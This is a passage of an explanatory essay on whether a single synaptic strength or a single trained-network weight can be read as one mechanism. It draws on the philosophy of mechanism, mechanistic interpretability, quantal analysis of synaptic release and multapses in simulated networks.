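# Can a single weight be read as a single mechanism? Synaptic strength and the parameters of trained neural networks

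## Weights, synapses and what counts as a mechanism

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many units that send signals to one another, and researchers usually describe each connection with a single number. The number for a connection between two nerve cells is its synaptic strength, in millivolts. A connection between artificial units has a weight, which a computer multiplies by one unit's output before adding the result to another unit's input. The builders of artificial networks took the idea of a weight from the synapse, and the two fields still share much of their vocabulary.

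Whether a single weight can be read as a single mechanism depends on what one wants to know about it. Suppose a table of connections in the cortex lists one of them as "0.2 mV", and the file of a trained network lists one of its parameters (the values that training sets) as "0.2". The table entry means that when the sending neuron fires once, the voltage of the receiving neuron rises by about 0.2 thousandths of a volt on average. The file entry specifies a step of arithmetic. Neither entry explains why the value is 0.2, what would have to change for it to become 0.3, or what the animal or the program would lose if the connection were gone.

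### What a synaptic strength measures

In *Neuronal Dynamics*, Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues divide a typical neuron into dendrites, which collect signals from other cells, a cell body, which combines them, and an axon, a fibre that carries the cell's output away. The output is a spike, or action potential, a voltage pulse of about 100 mV that lasts one or two milliseconds. Spikes from one neuron all look alike, so only their number and timing carry information. The axon of one cell meets the dendrite or body of another at a synapse. At most synapses in the vertebrate brain, a tiny gap separates the two cells. A spike that reaches the gap triggers the release of transmitter molecules. Receptors in the receiving cell's membrane detect these molecules and cause channels to open. Ions then flow in and change the voltage across the membrane. This change is a postsynaptic potential. If it raises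 the voltage, bringing the cell closer to firing, it is an excitatory postsynaptic potential, or EPSP.

As long as only a few spikes arrive, the shifts roughly add up:

voltage ≈ resting voltage + sum of the postsynaptic potentials

A neuron rests at about −65 mV and fires when its voltage rises about 20 to 30 mV above that. Gerstner and colleagues put a single EPSP at around 1 mV and conclude that 20 to 50 spikes must arrive within a short window to make the cell fire. If each EPSP were 0.2 mV, the cell would need at least 100 spikes. Connections that weak are not unusual. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons*, a review of measurements from rodent and human brains, gives 0.09 mV for one type of connection within layer 6 of the somatosensory cortex, the area that handles touch.

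Getting one such number takes a lot of averaging. For *Probabilistic inference of short-term synaptic plasticity in neocortical microcircuits*, the experimenters recorded from four cells at a time in slices of visual cortex from young mice. They made the cells fire five spikes in quick succession, repeated this every 18 seconds, and averaged the EPSPs over 20 to 40 repetitions. Each connection's responses varied enough between repetitions that the experimenters plotted them in a histogram and fitted a bell curve to it. They discarded connections whose mean fell below 0.015 mV.

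The mean also depends on the conditions of the experiment. Temperature and the calcium in the surrounding fluid both affect how readily the sending cell releases transmitter, so *Shared and divergent principles* lists both beside the strengths it compiles.

A connection's *effective synaptic strength* is the average response of the receiving neuron to one spike of the sending neuron, given as a single number regardless of what produces the response. Two neurons may meet at several places, each of which an anatomist would call a synapse (here, a *contact*), and the number then covers all the contacts together.

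### What an artificial weight is, and where it came from

An artificial unit does something much simpler. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the outputs of other units, the w's are the weights, and b is the constant. The function f has to be nonlinear, since otherwise any stack of such units would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A common choice is rectification, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. If a sending unit's output is 3 and its weight is 0.2, it contributes 0.6 to the total. If the other weighted inputs and the constant add up to 0.5, the receiving unit's output is 1.1.

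Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values and measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, in a single quantity called the loss. It then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and *gradient descent* moves each weight a small step against it:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

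With a step size of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.195. After many such steps the network performs its task, but its makers may have little idea how. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that this is an odd position, because a researcher knows every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can alter the network at any point, yet still does not understand the system. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that seeks this understanding by finding the mechanisms inside trained networks.

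An early model of the neuron already left out much of the synapse's biology. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as a device that either fires or does not. It fires if the number of excitatory synapses active at the same moment exceeds a threshold and no inhibitory synapse is active. A sending cell with three synapses on the receiving cell therefore counts three times as much as a cell with one, so the forerunner of the weight was the number of synapses between two cells. They assumed that a synapse's position on the neuron and its previous activity did not matter, and that the wiring never changed. They knew that real nervous systems learn, and showed that a fictitious net with fixed connections could reproduce the behavior of a net that changes. But they wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence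 to be a factual explanation". They thought the changes themselves depended on electrical and chemical variables that the calculus leaves out.

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described an early learning machine in which each unit in the middle of the network had a "value" that grew with activity. This value belonged to the sending unit and applied to all of its outgoing connections, so it was not yet quite a weight in the modern sense. Rosenblatt allowed that it might be an amplitude, a frequency, a latency or a probability that the signal gets through. His demonstration that such a machine could learn did not depend on which of the four it was.

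Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, defend the modern version of the abstraction. Physiologists of vision found that they could predict a neuron's firing rate fairly well from a weighted sum of its input rates followed by a simple nonlinearity, and the artificial unit is that description written as a formula. Cao and Yamins call it provisional and "definitely not" completely accurate, but argue that a model built from such units can still be good enough for the capacity one wants to explain, provided the errors are small or have little bearing on that capacity. That seems right, but the argument supports the weight only as part of a model of a whole network, so it gives no reason to expect a single weight to correspond to a single mechanism.

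### Summaries and mechanisms

Philosophers of science have a fairly developed account of the difference between describing what a thing does and explaining how it does it. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. Their opening example is the synapse. The entities are the two neurons, the transmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing, binding and depolarising. A description of the mechanism has to cover these stages without a gap. If a mechanism is written as A → B → C, the explanation is in what the arrows stand for, and it is incomplete if nobody can say how one stage leads to the next.

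Other definitions differ in emphasis. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, adopts Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided strict necessary and sufficient conditions. The definitions share two ideas that are enough for the question here. A mechanism has parts that do different things, and one can, at least in principle, change one part without changing the others.

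By that standard the synapse is a mechanism, but "0.2 mV" does not describe that mechanism. The number gives the voltage change in the receiving cell (the last stage) that follows a spike in the sending cell (the first stage), and omits everything in between. It is a *phenomenological* quantity, meaning that it summarises behaviour.

An equation can summarize a phenomenon extremely well without explaining it. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) discusses the equations Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to describe the spike in 1952. In their equation for the current across the membrane, the potassium current varies with a quantity n⁴ and the sodium current with a product m³h. From it they could derive the shape of the spike, its threshold, its speed and several other features. But they refused to interpret m³h as the chance that three particles in the membrane have all moved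 into place and that a fourth is not blocking the way. They wrote that equations "of very different form" would probably have fitted as well, so the success of theirs was no evidence for the particles. Researchers later isolated the proteins that form the ion channels and worked out how they open and close. Some features of the equations do correspond to features of the channels, which Craver attributes to luck.

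For Craver, the practical difference is in which "what if" questions a person can answer. A barometer predicts the weather, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Someone who knows about sodium channels can explain why tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks them, abolishes the spike, and can work out what a change in channel density would do. A summary also supports some of these predictions, but it doesn't show the conditions under which it will fail.

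Kaplan and Craver (2011) made this a requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. A mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if the model's elements can plausibly be mapped to elements of the mechanism. In the fuller wording that Cao and Yamins quote, the model's variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations. Ross (2014) challenges this requirement in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analysing a mathematical model that, she argues, neuroscientists use to explain even though the mechanist framework cannot accommodate it. If she is right, a number might help to explain something without standing for any part, but this would not make the number a mechanism.

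A more serious complication is that mechanisms nest. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that one researcher may treat a neuron's firing as the simple activity of a component, while another tries to explain that firing by the opening and closing of channels. They deny that any one level is the properly mechanistic one. Effective synaptic strength may therefore be more than a summary. In a model of how a thousand neurons detect an edge, "this cell excites that one by 0.2 mV" may correspond to a real causal relation between real components, which would meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement at that level. A model of the synapse, however, would have to explain the 0.2 mV itself.

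The parameter in the file easily meets the requirement, since multiplying by 0.2 is a step the computer carries out and anyone can change it without touching the rest. But it does so at the level of the arithmetic, where, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, there is essentially nothing left to find out. Researchers still lack the algorithm, meaning which variables the network computes, and in what order, to get from input to output. Williams and colleagues report that parameters, like single units, often fail to map cleanly onto meaningful functions at that higher level. The two numbers are therefore hard to interpret for different reasons. A synaptic strength leaves out the biology underlying it, whereas nothing lies beneath a trained weight and only its contribution to the whole network is unclear.

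### Three readings of "this weight is one mechanism"

Splitting the claim into three parts helps compare the two cases. This is a working distinction, which the philosophers above do not propose.

On the *composition* reading, to call a weight a single mechanism is to claim that one process sets its value. A weight's composition is the set of lower-level quantities that jointly fix that value. On the *intervention* reading, there is one way to change the value, so "raise it to 0.3" is a complete instruction. On the *role* reading, the weight has one function, which is to make one contribution to the behaviour of the whole network, and one can state on which inputs it does so. This reading is close to Machamer and colleagues' view of functions as the roles that entities and activities play in a mechanism.

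An invented example shows how the readings differ. A sending neuron has a single site that can release a packet of transmitter. It releases one on half of its spikes, and each packet produces 0.4 mV in the receiving cell, so the average is 0.2 mV per spike. One drug makes the neuron release a packet on three spikes in four, which raises the average to 0.3 mV. Another drug leaves release unchanged but makes the receptors respond more strongly, so each packet produces 0.6 mV and the average also rises to 0.3 mV. Both drugs change the entry in the table in the same way, but the receiving cell gets nothing on a quarter of the spikes with the first drug and on half of them with the second.

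Real synapses work like this too, with more variables. *Modulation of Ion Channels in the Axon* defines synaptic strength as the product of release probability, the number of release sites and the response to one packet of neurotransmitter. It adds that changes in release and changes in the receiving cell's sensitivity have the same effect on the average response, but only changes in release alter the synapse's variability.

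So this connection fails the composition and intervention readings, but it may still pass the role reading. If the two neurons are part of a reflex path that pulls a limb away from heat, and do nothing else, then the connection has one function, no matter how many quantities determine its strength.

A parameter in a trained network can be the reverse case. Suppose the sending unit is active when a text contains either a date or a street address, and the receiving unit helps to predict the next word in both cases. The weight between them is one stored number with no hidden factors, and one edit changes it. But setting it to zero makes the network worse at both dates and addresses, so the weight meets the criteria of composition and intervention but not role.

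Composition and intervention also do not always correspond. Cooling a slice of brain is a single intervention, but it changes several properties of the synapses at once.

Much confusion comes from switching between the readings. An engineer can cleanly overwrite a parameter even if it has several jobs. Similarly, a physiologist who finds three factors behind a synaptic strength hasn't shown that the synapse has three jobs. Each reading needs its own kind of evidence. Drugs and the statistics of repeated responses are evidence about composition. A connection's role depends on the rest of the network and the network's inputs, so it can't be determined by examining that connection alone.

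### Ablation, features, circuits and superposition

The simplest experiment interpretability researchers use to study the role of a weight or component is *ablation*, in which they set it to zero and measure how the network's output changes. The result depends on the input. In the unit described earlier, the weight of 0.2 contributed 0.6 to a total of 1.1, so ablating it would cut the output to 0.5. On another input, where everything else adds up to −1, the total is −0.4 with the weight and −1 without it. Rectification turns both totals into zero, so the ablation has no effect. An experimenter who tried only inputs like this would wrongly conclude that the weight does nothing.

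A *feature* is, roughly, a property of the input that the network detects and uses, such as a vertical edge in a picture or a positive tone in a review. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers use the word both for the property itself and for whatever represents it inside the network, and that the two uses raise quite different questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers cannot observe them directly and have to posit them, then test whether they exist. A *circuit* is a group of features or units, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out a recognisable part of the computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) counts features, circuits and learned algorithms as the mechanisms the field is looking for, but adds that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Most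 of this work examines the activity that inputs produce in the network, whereas *weight-based interpretability* tries to explain the network from its parameters.

In *superposition*, features or computations share units or weights, so a network carries more of them than it has units. Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual units might each represent one visual attribute. Williams and colleagues report that, as networks grew, many researchers came to suspect that features are spread over several units, as directions nearly at right angles to each other.

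The smallest case fits on paper. Take two units and three features, and let each feature be an arrow in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

- feature A sets the two units to (1, 0)
- feature B sets them to (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C sets them to (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit can detect A by taking input from the first unit with a weight of 1. It receives 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is, and rectification removes the −0.5. Two units can now represent three features. But when A and B occur together, the later unit receives only 0.5, half the signal it gets from A alone. This loss may matter little if the features seldom occur together.

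Any weight on a connection from the first unit multiplies a signal that A, B and C all contribute to. A weight of 0.2 passes on a fifth of that signal, but we can't tell from the value alone whether the network's performance depends on all three contributions or only one.

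## Release sites, release probability and receptor response

The idea that a synaptic strength is the product of three factors comes from experiments on frog muscle in the early 1950s. The junction between a nerve and a muscle fibre is a giant synapse with thousands of vesicles, the small sacs in which the sending cell stores its transmitter. Now and then a vesicle empties into the gap without a spike, and the muscle fibre shows a tiny "miniature" potential. When the experimenters made the nerve fire, the response varied at random from one spike to the next, but each response was a whole-number multiple of the miniature potential (Brock, Thomazeau and colleagues, 2020, *A Practical Guide to Using CV Analysis*). del Castillo and Katz (1954), in *Quantal components of the end-plate potential*, built a statistical model on this observation, in which transmitter leaves the cell in packets of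 a standard size, or quanta, and the number of packets each spike releases varies by chance.

### The quantal model

The model describes a connection with three numbers. N is the number of release sites, p is the probability that a site releases its packet when a spike arrives, and q, the quantal size, is the receiving cell's response to one packet. In the model, all sites are identical and act independently.

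A single site adds q to the response with probability p and otherwise adds nothing, so its average contribution is pq. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For one site this is pq² − p²q², or p(1 − p)q². Averages always add up, and variances do too if the sites are independent. N sites therefore give:

mean = Npq

variance = Npq²(1 − p)

The mean response to a spike is the effective synaptic strength. A spike has no effect if all N sites fail to release, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the release probability at each site.

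Two synapses can have the same mean response but differ in variance and in how often they fail. In an invented example, synapse A has ten release sites, a release probability of 0.2 and a quantal size of 0.1 mV. Synapse B has five sites, a release probability of 0.8 and a quantal size of 0.05 mV. Both have a mean response of 0.2 mV, so a table of connections would list the same value for each. But the variance is 0.016 mV² for A and 0.002 mV² for B. A produces no response in the receiving cell on about 11% of spikes, compared with about 0.03% for B.

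The two synapses also differ in how they can change. Doubling p in A, from 0.2 to 0.4, doubles its strength. B cannot double its strength this way, because p cannot exceed 1. If every site released a packet on every spike, the mean response would reach only 0.25 mV in B, compared with 1 mV in A. Doubling the strength of B requires adding release sites or making the receiving cell respond more strongly to each packet.

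For A, all three routes are open, and they lead to different synapses:

| Change to synapse A | Mean (mV) | Variance (mV²) | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.016 | 11% |
| N from 10 to 20 | 0.4 | 0.032 | 1% |
| p from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.6% |
| q from 0.1 to 0.2 mV | 0.4 | 0.064 | 11% |

Doubling q leaves the synapse as unreliable as before and makes the successful responses larger, while doubling p or N nearly abolishes the failures.

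### Separating the factors that the mean hides

A recording under one set of conditions gives a mean and a variance, which are not enough to determine three unknowns. The failure rate would provide a third number, but background noise often makes it hard to tell a failure from a small response. A more common solution is to change the release probability, p, and record again.

It works because p can be eliminated from the formulas. Since the mean is Npq, p equals the mean divided by Nq. Putting this into the formula for the variance gives:

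variance = q × mean − mean²/N

If an experimenter changes p and leaves N and q alone, all the measurements should fall on this one curve. It is a parabola that starts at zero, peaks when p is 0.5, and returns to zero when every site releases every time. The arithmetic is easier after dividing both sides by the mean:

variance ÷ mean = q − mean/N

The ratio of variance to mean falls in a straight line as the mean rises. In synapse A the ratio is 0.08 mV when the mean is 0.2 mV. Doubling p raises the mean to 0.4 mV and the variance to 0.024 mV², and the ratio falls to 0.06 mV. The ratio drops by 0.02 mV as the mean rises by 0.2 mV, so 1/N is 0.1 and N is 10. Extending the line back to a mean of zero gives a ratio of 0.1 mV, which is q. For synapse B one would have to lower p instead. Halving it gives a mean of 0.1 mV and a ratio of 0.03 mV, against 0.01 mV at the original mean of 0.2 mV. The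 same steps then yield five sites and a quantal size of 0.05 mV, which distinguishes synapse B from synapse A even though both have the same entry in the table.

*Unveiling the Synaptic Function and Structure Using Paired Recordings* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains how physiologists do this with variance-mean analysis. Release depends on calcium entering the sending cell, so they change p by changing the calcium in the surrounding fluid. In one pair of connected cells in rat cortex, the fitted curve gave a quantal size of 0.09 mV and slightly more than five release sites. The procedure is laborious. According to *Estimation of the time course of neurotransmitter release at central synapses*, it takes at least 100 to 200 responses at each of several release probabilities. Some of these probabilities must be fairly high, because when p is very low the term mean²/N nearly vanishes,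 and the measurements reveal q but give almost no information about N.

Variance-mean analysis can show that a change to a synapse affected one factor but not the others. *Selective, genetically induced increase in synaptic vesicle priming* reports on mice with a mutation in Munc13-1, a protein that prepares vesicles for release. At connections from pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons of the cortex and hippocampus) to a type of inhibitory neuron, the average release probability was 0.62 in the mutants and 0.30 in ordinary mice. The estimates of N were similar, at 11.4 and 10.5, and so were the quantal sizes, measured as currents. When the experimenters tried to raise p further with extra calcium and a drug that blocks potassium channels, it rose to 0.73 in ordinary mice but only to 0.82 in the mutants, an increase too small to be statistically significant. The ordinary synapses,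 like A, had room for p to more than double, while the mutant ones, like B, did not.

### Where the assumptions fail

Brock and colleagues list the assumptions behind these formulas: every site has the same p and q, each site releases at most one packet per spike, the sites are independent, and N stays constant during the experiment. They consider a uniform q the least biologically plausible. Synapses lie at different distances along the receiving cell's dendrites, and signals from farther out weaken more on their way to the cell body, where the electrode usually sits.

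Uneven sites are less of a problem than one might expect. *Variance analysis as a method to predict the locus of plasticity* compared simulated groups of identical synapses with groups in which release probability varied by half its mean and quantal size by 30%. When the number of synapses changed, the statistics responded in the same way in both. The formulas suggest that this was partly luck, because with those numbers uneven release probabilities lower the variance by about 11% and uneven quantal sizes raise it by 9%, so the two errors almost cancel.

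Receptor saturation is more serious if a site can release several packets at once. If the first packet occupies most of the receptors, the next adds less than q, and the mean is no longer Npq. It is unclear how often this matters. Brock and colleagues think one packet is probably enough to saturate the receptors at many synapses in the brain, but *The Small and Dynamic Pre-primed Pool at the Release Site* cites hippocampal measurements in which the typical response was less than half the saturated response. Qi and colleagues conclude that some connections release single packets and others several, depending on the type of synapse, the area of cortex and the species.

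The meaning of N changes accordingly. Some physiologists take it to be the number of specialised zones where vesicles can fuse with the membrane, and others take it to be the number of vesicles waiting there. The fitted value can be useful either way, but it doesn't show which structure N represents.

Many real connections do not fit the model. In *Quantal Analysis Reveals a Functional Correlation between Presynaptic and Postsynaptic Efficacy*, Hardingham, Read and colleagues recorded from 180 connected pairs of neurons in the visual cortex of young rats and found an acceptable fit for only 62. Fits usually failed because the responses did not fall into clear steps, which could mean that q varied too much or that the recording was too noisy. The mean response could still be measured for the other 118 pairs.

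### What sets the response to one packet

Physiologists usually treat q as a property of the receiving cell, and N and p as properties of the sending cell. This division is only approximate, because q, the response to one packet, depends on the number and density of receptors and also on where the packet opens relative to them and how much transmitter it contains.

At most excitatory synapses in the brain, the transmitter is glutamate, and AMPA receptors produce most of the fast response. Lorincz, Ashaber and Nusser (2025), in *Altered Molecular Composition of a Specific Subset of Prefrontal Cortical Excitatory Synapses*, name the density of these receptors as the main determinant of quantal size. *Nano-Organization at the Synapse* describes an older view in which the number of receptors determines synaptic strength. The number is the density multiplied by the area of the contact, so either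 can change while the other stays fixed. Packing 100 receptors into half the area doubles their density without changing their number, while a contact with twice the area at the same density has twice as many receptors.

Glutamate disperses very quickly and AMPA receptors bind it weakly, so a receptor is less likely to open the further it is from the point of release. The response therefore depends on the number of receptors close to that point rather than the total number, and a higher density puts more receptors there.

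Some cells in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, receive input from both the eye and the cortex. *The number and distribution of AMPA receptor channels* reports that the synapses from the eye are about half the size of those from the cortex but contain similar numbers of AMPA receptors, which implies roughly double the density. This should make the response to each packet slightly larger at the synapses from the eye. Recordings have found no difference, perhaps because other sources of variation hide a modest effect. Density alone is evidently a poor guide to q, at least when the synapses differ in size.

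Computer models show more clearly how much position matters. In *Computational modeling of trans-synaptic nanocolumns, a modulator of synaptic transmission*, the peak current falls as the release site moves from the centre of the synapse towards a point 300 nanometres away, especially for small packets. *Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength* compares three arrangements. When release sites and receptors are both scattered evenly, a packet opens about 15 receptors at the peak. Gathering the receptors into a cluster raises this to 20, and placing the release sites directly opposite the cluster raises it to 35. The last arrangement also makes the response far less variable.

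Clustering has a different effect if the vesicles do not line up with the clusters. *Nanoscale architecture of synaptic vesicles and scaffolding complexes revealed by cryo-electron tomography* simulated release from individual vesicles, with the receptors either clustered or placed at random. The average number of open receptors was the same in both cases, but clustering increased the variation between packets because vesicles near a cluster produced larger responses and others produced smaller ones. In that case, the mean does not show how q varies between packets, or the values of N and p.

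The packet's contents come from the sending cell. *Quantal amplitude at the cone ribbon synapse can be adjusted by changes in cytosolic glutamate* showed that adding glutamate inside a cone, a light-sensitive cell of the retina, enlarged the response to a single packet. These responses are normally small, although the estimated density of receptors exceeds 5,000 per square micrometre. The gap at this synapse is unusually large and probably keeps the responses small by diluting the transmitter. So a change in q doesn't prove that the receiving cell has changed. The quantal model treats q as one of three basic factors, but q itself combines several others.

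### Which factor makes a synapse strong

In a single synapse that fits the model, raising any factor by 10% raises the mean by 10%, so no factor matters more than another. Researchers who report that one factor "determines" strength are comparing many synapses, and they mean that this factor differs between strong and weak ones. Which factor they identify therefore depends on how much each one varies in the sample, and it can change with the conditions.

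Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022), in *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, demonstrated this at single boutons, the swellings along an axon that release transmitter. In cultured slices of rat hippocampus, they gave individual neurons the gene for a protein that fluoresces when it binds glutamate. They made one neuron fire single spikes and used a laser microscope to scan one of its boutons every two milliseconds, over many trials. A flash indicated that the bouton had released glutamate, and a brighter flash indicated that it had released more.

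The experimenters measured 27 boutons in fluid with 1 mM of calcium and again with 4 mM. The chance that a bouton released anything rose from 0.26 to 0.87 on average. This chance can be higher than p, the release probability per vesicle in the quantal model, because a bouton with several vesicles ready has several chances to release one. Fitting the model gave a median of three vesicles per bouton and a p of 0.08 in low calcium and 0.79 in high calcium. The flashes from successful releases also became about twice as bright, which fits with several vesicles emptying at once. As an independent check on q, the experimenters replaced calcium with strontium, which makes vesicles empty one after another rather than together. The separate flashes were about the size the model predicted.

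In low calcium, the release probability p alone accounted for 85% of the variation in strength between boutons, and N had no significant relation to strength. In high calcium, p accounted for 42% and N for 28%. The difference arose because p varied more than twentyfold in low calcium, from 0.01 to 0.23, while estimates of N ranged from 1 to 8. In high calcium, p was close to its maximum of 1 at many boutons, so it could not differ much between them, and the number of vesicles limited how much a bouton could release. Dürst and colleagues regard the low concentration as close to that in an awake animal's brain, but they do not know in which range these synapses work during behavior.

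The percentages need careful reading because Dürst and colleagues calculated strength as the product of the fitted N, p and q instead of measuring it separately, so some relation between p and strength follows from the arithmetic. Different pairs of N and p also fitted the data almost equally well, and the researchers chose the smallest N that came close to the best fit. Their q is the brightness of a flash, which depends mostly on the fluorescent protein and the microscope and does not reflect the receiving cell's receptors. The finding that q hardly mattered therefore applies only to the sending side. They also recorded from seven connected pairs of neurons, where the extra calcium increased the current in the receiving cell about sixfold, so the receptors can pass on much of the increase from the sending side.

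Loebel, Silberberg and colleagues (2009) found a different pattern in the cortex, reported in *Multiquantal Release Underlies the Distribution of Synaptic Efficacies in the Neocortex*. They studied 20 connections between large neurons in layer 5 of the rat somatosensory cortex, with strengths from 0.54 to 7.2 mV. They estimated p from how the average response shrank during a short burst of spikes, then found the N that best reproduced the variability. Their estimates of N averaged 53 release sites and ranged from 7 to 170. Strong connections had more sites than weak ones. Neither p, which averaged 0.46, nor q, which averaged 0.13 mV, was significantly related to strength.

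Fifty-three sites is surprisingly many, because two such cells typically share only four to eight contacts, so each contact would have to release several packets at once. Loebel and colleagues therefore looked for a lower limit that did not depend on the size of the responses. They counted failures, deliberately erring on the side of too many, and calculated the smallest number of sites that could produce a failure rate that low. For 15 connections the average limit was about 21, still well above the number of contacts. Three other connections did not fail once in about 400 responses.

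Hardingham and colleagues found much smaller numbers. For connections within layers 2 and 3 of the visual cortex, the 50 acceptable fits gave an average of 3.1 release sites (N), a release probability (p) of 0.47 and a quantal size (q) of 0.29 mV. Strength rose with q and p, which accounted for 64% and 34% of its variation, while N accounted for 1%. In nine pairs they could compare N with the number of contacts visible under the microscope, and the two agreed exactly in five.

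Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different layers. Among the 12 inputs to layer 5 cells that Hardingham and colleagues could fit, strength followed N and not p, as Loebel and colleagues found. The numbers of sites are harder to reconcile. For pairs of layer 5 cells, Loebel and colleagues found an average of 53 sites, compared with 3.4 in the seven connections that Hardingham and colleagues could fit. The connections in Loebel's sample were much stronger on average, so they would need more sites if q is similar. The methods probably contribute too. Loebel's relies on bursts of spikes, and Barri, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Repetitive Transmission at Chemical Synapses*, point out that the usual ways of estimating N, p and q suit steady conditions and have been difficult to extend to changing ones. Hardingham's requires visible steps in the responses, which blur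 when there are many sites or q is small, so it may miss the connections with the largest N. More recently, *Structural Properties of Synaptic Transmission and Temporal Dynamics* concluded that several vesicles leave a single release zone together at layer 5 connections in adult rats. This supports Loebel's explanation, though not necessarily a figure as high as 53.

### Would correlated factors rescue the single number?

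If the three factors always rose and fell together, a single number could stand for all of them. Two of them, p and q, should be correlated, because a large contact tends to have both a large zone for releasing transmitter and a large patch of receptors facing it. Hardingham and colleagues tested this and found the correlation, which held when they took the uncertainty of each estimate into account.

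The correlation between release probability (p) and quantal size is too loose for p to predict quantal size well. In layers 2 and 3, p accounted for 37% of the variation in quantal size. Quantal sizes there had a mean of 0.29 mV and a standard deviation of 0.15 mV, and knowing p would reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.12 mV. The number of release sites (N) tended to be lower where p was higher, so the three factors did not all increase together. That relation may be partly an artefact, because the fits determine the product of N and p better than they determine either one.

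Although p and q are correlated across cortical synapses, perhaps because of growth or the history of activity at each contact, changing one at a given synapse does not automatically change the other. Hardingham and colleagues recorded five connections at both room temperature and body temperature. Warming raised p, while N stayed the same and q remained similar. *The Small and Dynamic Pre-primed Pool* describes hippocampal synapses in which p fell sharply during a train of spikes, but the size of the successful responses did not fall with it.

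For this reason, even a perfect correlation between p and q would only partly justify reading the single number as a single mechanism. If every connection in a piece of cortex has three release sites and q is always 0.6 mV times p, the strength is 1.8 mV times p², and a reader who sees "0.45 mV" in the table can work out that p is 0.5 and q is 0.3 mV. If p then rises to 0.75 while q stays the same, the strength becomes 0.675 mV. The old rule would now give a release probability of 0.61 and a quantal size of 0.37 mV, and both would be wrong.

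## Several synapses between the same two neurons

A connection with several contacts is a *multapse*. Each contact can have more than one release site, and N in the quantal model is the total number of sites across the connection. An N of 6 could therefore mean one contact with six sites, six contacts with one site each, or something in between.

A multapse is also different from an *autapse*, which is a connection from a neuron to itself, although an autapse with two contacts is both.

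### Multapses in simulated networks

Builders of simulated networks have to decide whether to allow multapses, and many published descriptions do not make this decision clear. Senk, Kriener and colleagues (2021), in *Connectivity Concepts in Neuronal Network Modeling*, use "connection" for a single link in a simulation, which may represent one contact or several. They point out that a phrase such as "connected randomly with connection probability p" fits several different networks. The most common random rule, pairwise Bernoulli, considers each pair of neurons once and links them with probability p, so no pair can get two links. Other rules fix the number of links and draw the neurons at random. If the same neuron can be drawn more than once, some pairs can get two or more links.

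Suppose 100 neurons send signals to 100 others, and p is 0.5. Each receiving neuron should then get 50 links on average, but the rules produce different networks:

| Rule | Links per receiving neuron (mean ± standard deviation) | Different senders per receiving neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bernoulli | 50 ± 5 | 50 |
| Fixed number per receiver, no multapses | exactly 50 | 50 |
| Fixed number per receiver, multapses allowed | exactly 50 | 39.5 |
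| Fixed total, no multapses | 50 ± 5 | 50 |
| Fixed total, multapses allowed | 50 ± 7 | 39.3 |

The 39.5 in the third row follows from the chance that a given sender is missed in all 50 draws, which is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. About 31 senders have one link to the receiving neuron, and about 9 have two or more. If a modeller took p from an experiment in which half of all pairs were connected, only about 40% of pairs in the resulting network would therefore be connected.

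Multapses also make the input more uneven. If each link has a strength of 0.2 mV, the links to one receiving neuron add up to 10 mV with or without multapses, but multapses make a few senders contribute 0.4 mV or more each. If the senders fire independently and equally often, the variance of the input is proportional to the sum of the senders' squared strengths, which is about 49% higher with multapses. The effect shrinks in sparser networks. With 1,000 possible senders and 100 links per receiving neuron, each receiving neuron has about 95 different senders, and the variance rises by about 10%.

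Small differences between the rules for connecting neurons can change how a network behaves. Senk and colleagues simulated two networks of 12,500 neurons with the same total number of links. In the first, every neuron received the same number of links, and in the second, every neuron sent the same number. Average activity was similar, but individual firing rates were nearly equal in the first network and widely spread in the second.

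NEST, a program for simulating networks of neurons, has a switch that allows multapses. According to NEST's *Connection Management* page, the switch is on by default and applies only within a single connection command. A second command that links the same two groups of neurons can therefore create multapses even if the user has turned the switch off for both commands.

Few modellers use this option. Senk and colleagues reviewed 42 published models and found one that allowed multapses, 37 that did not and four that were unclear. They did not count models in which a single strong link represents several biological contacts. So in most simulations, as in artificial networks, each pair of neurons has at most one weight.

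### How many contacts two neurons share

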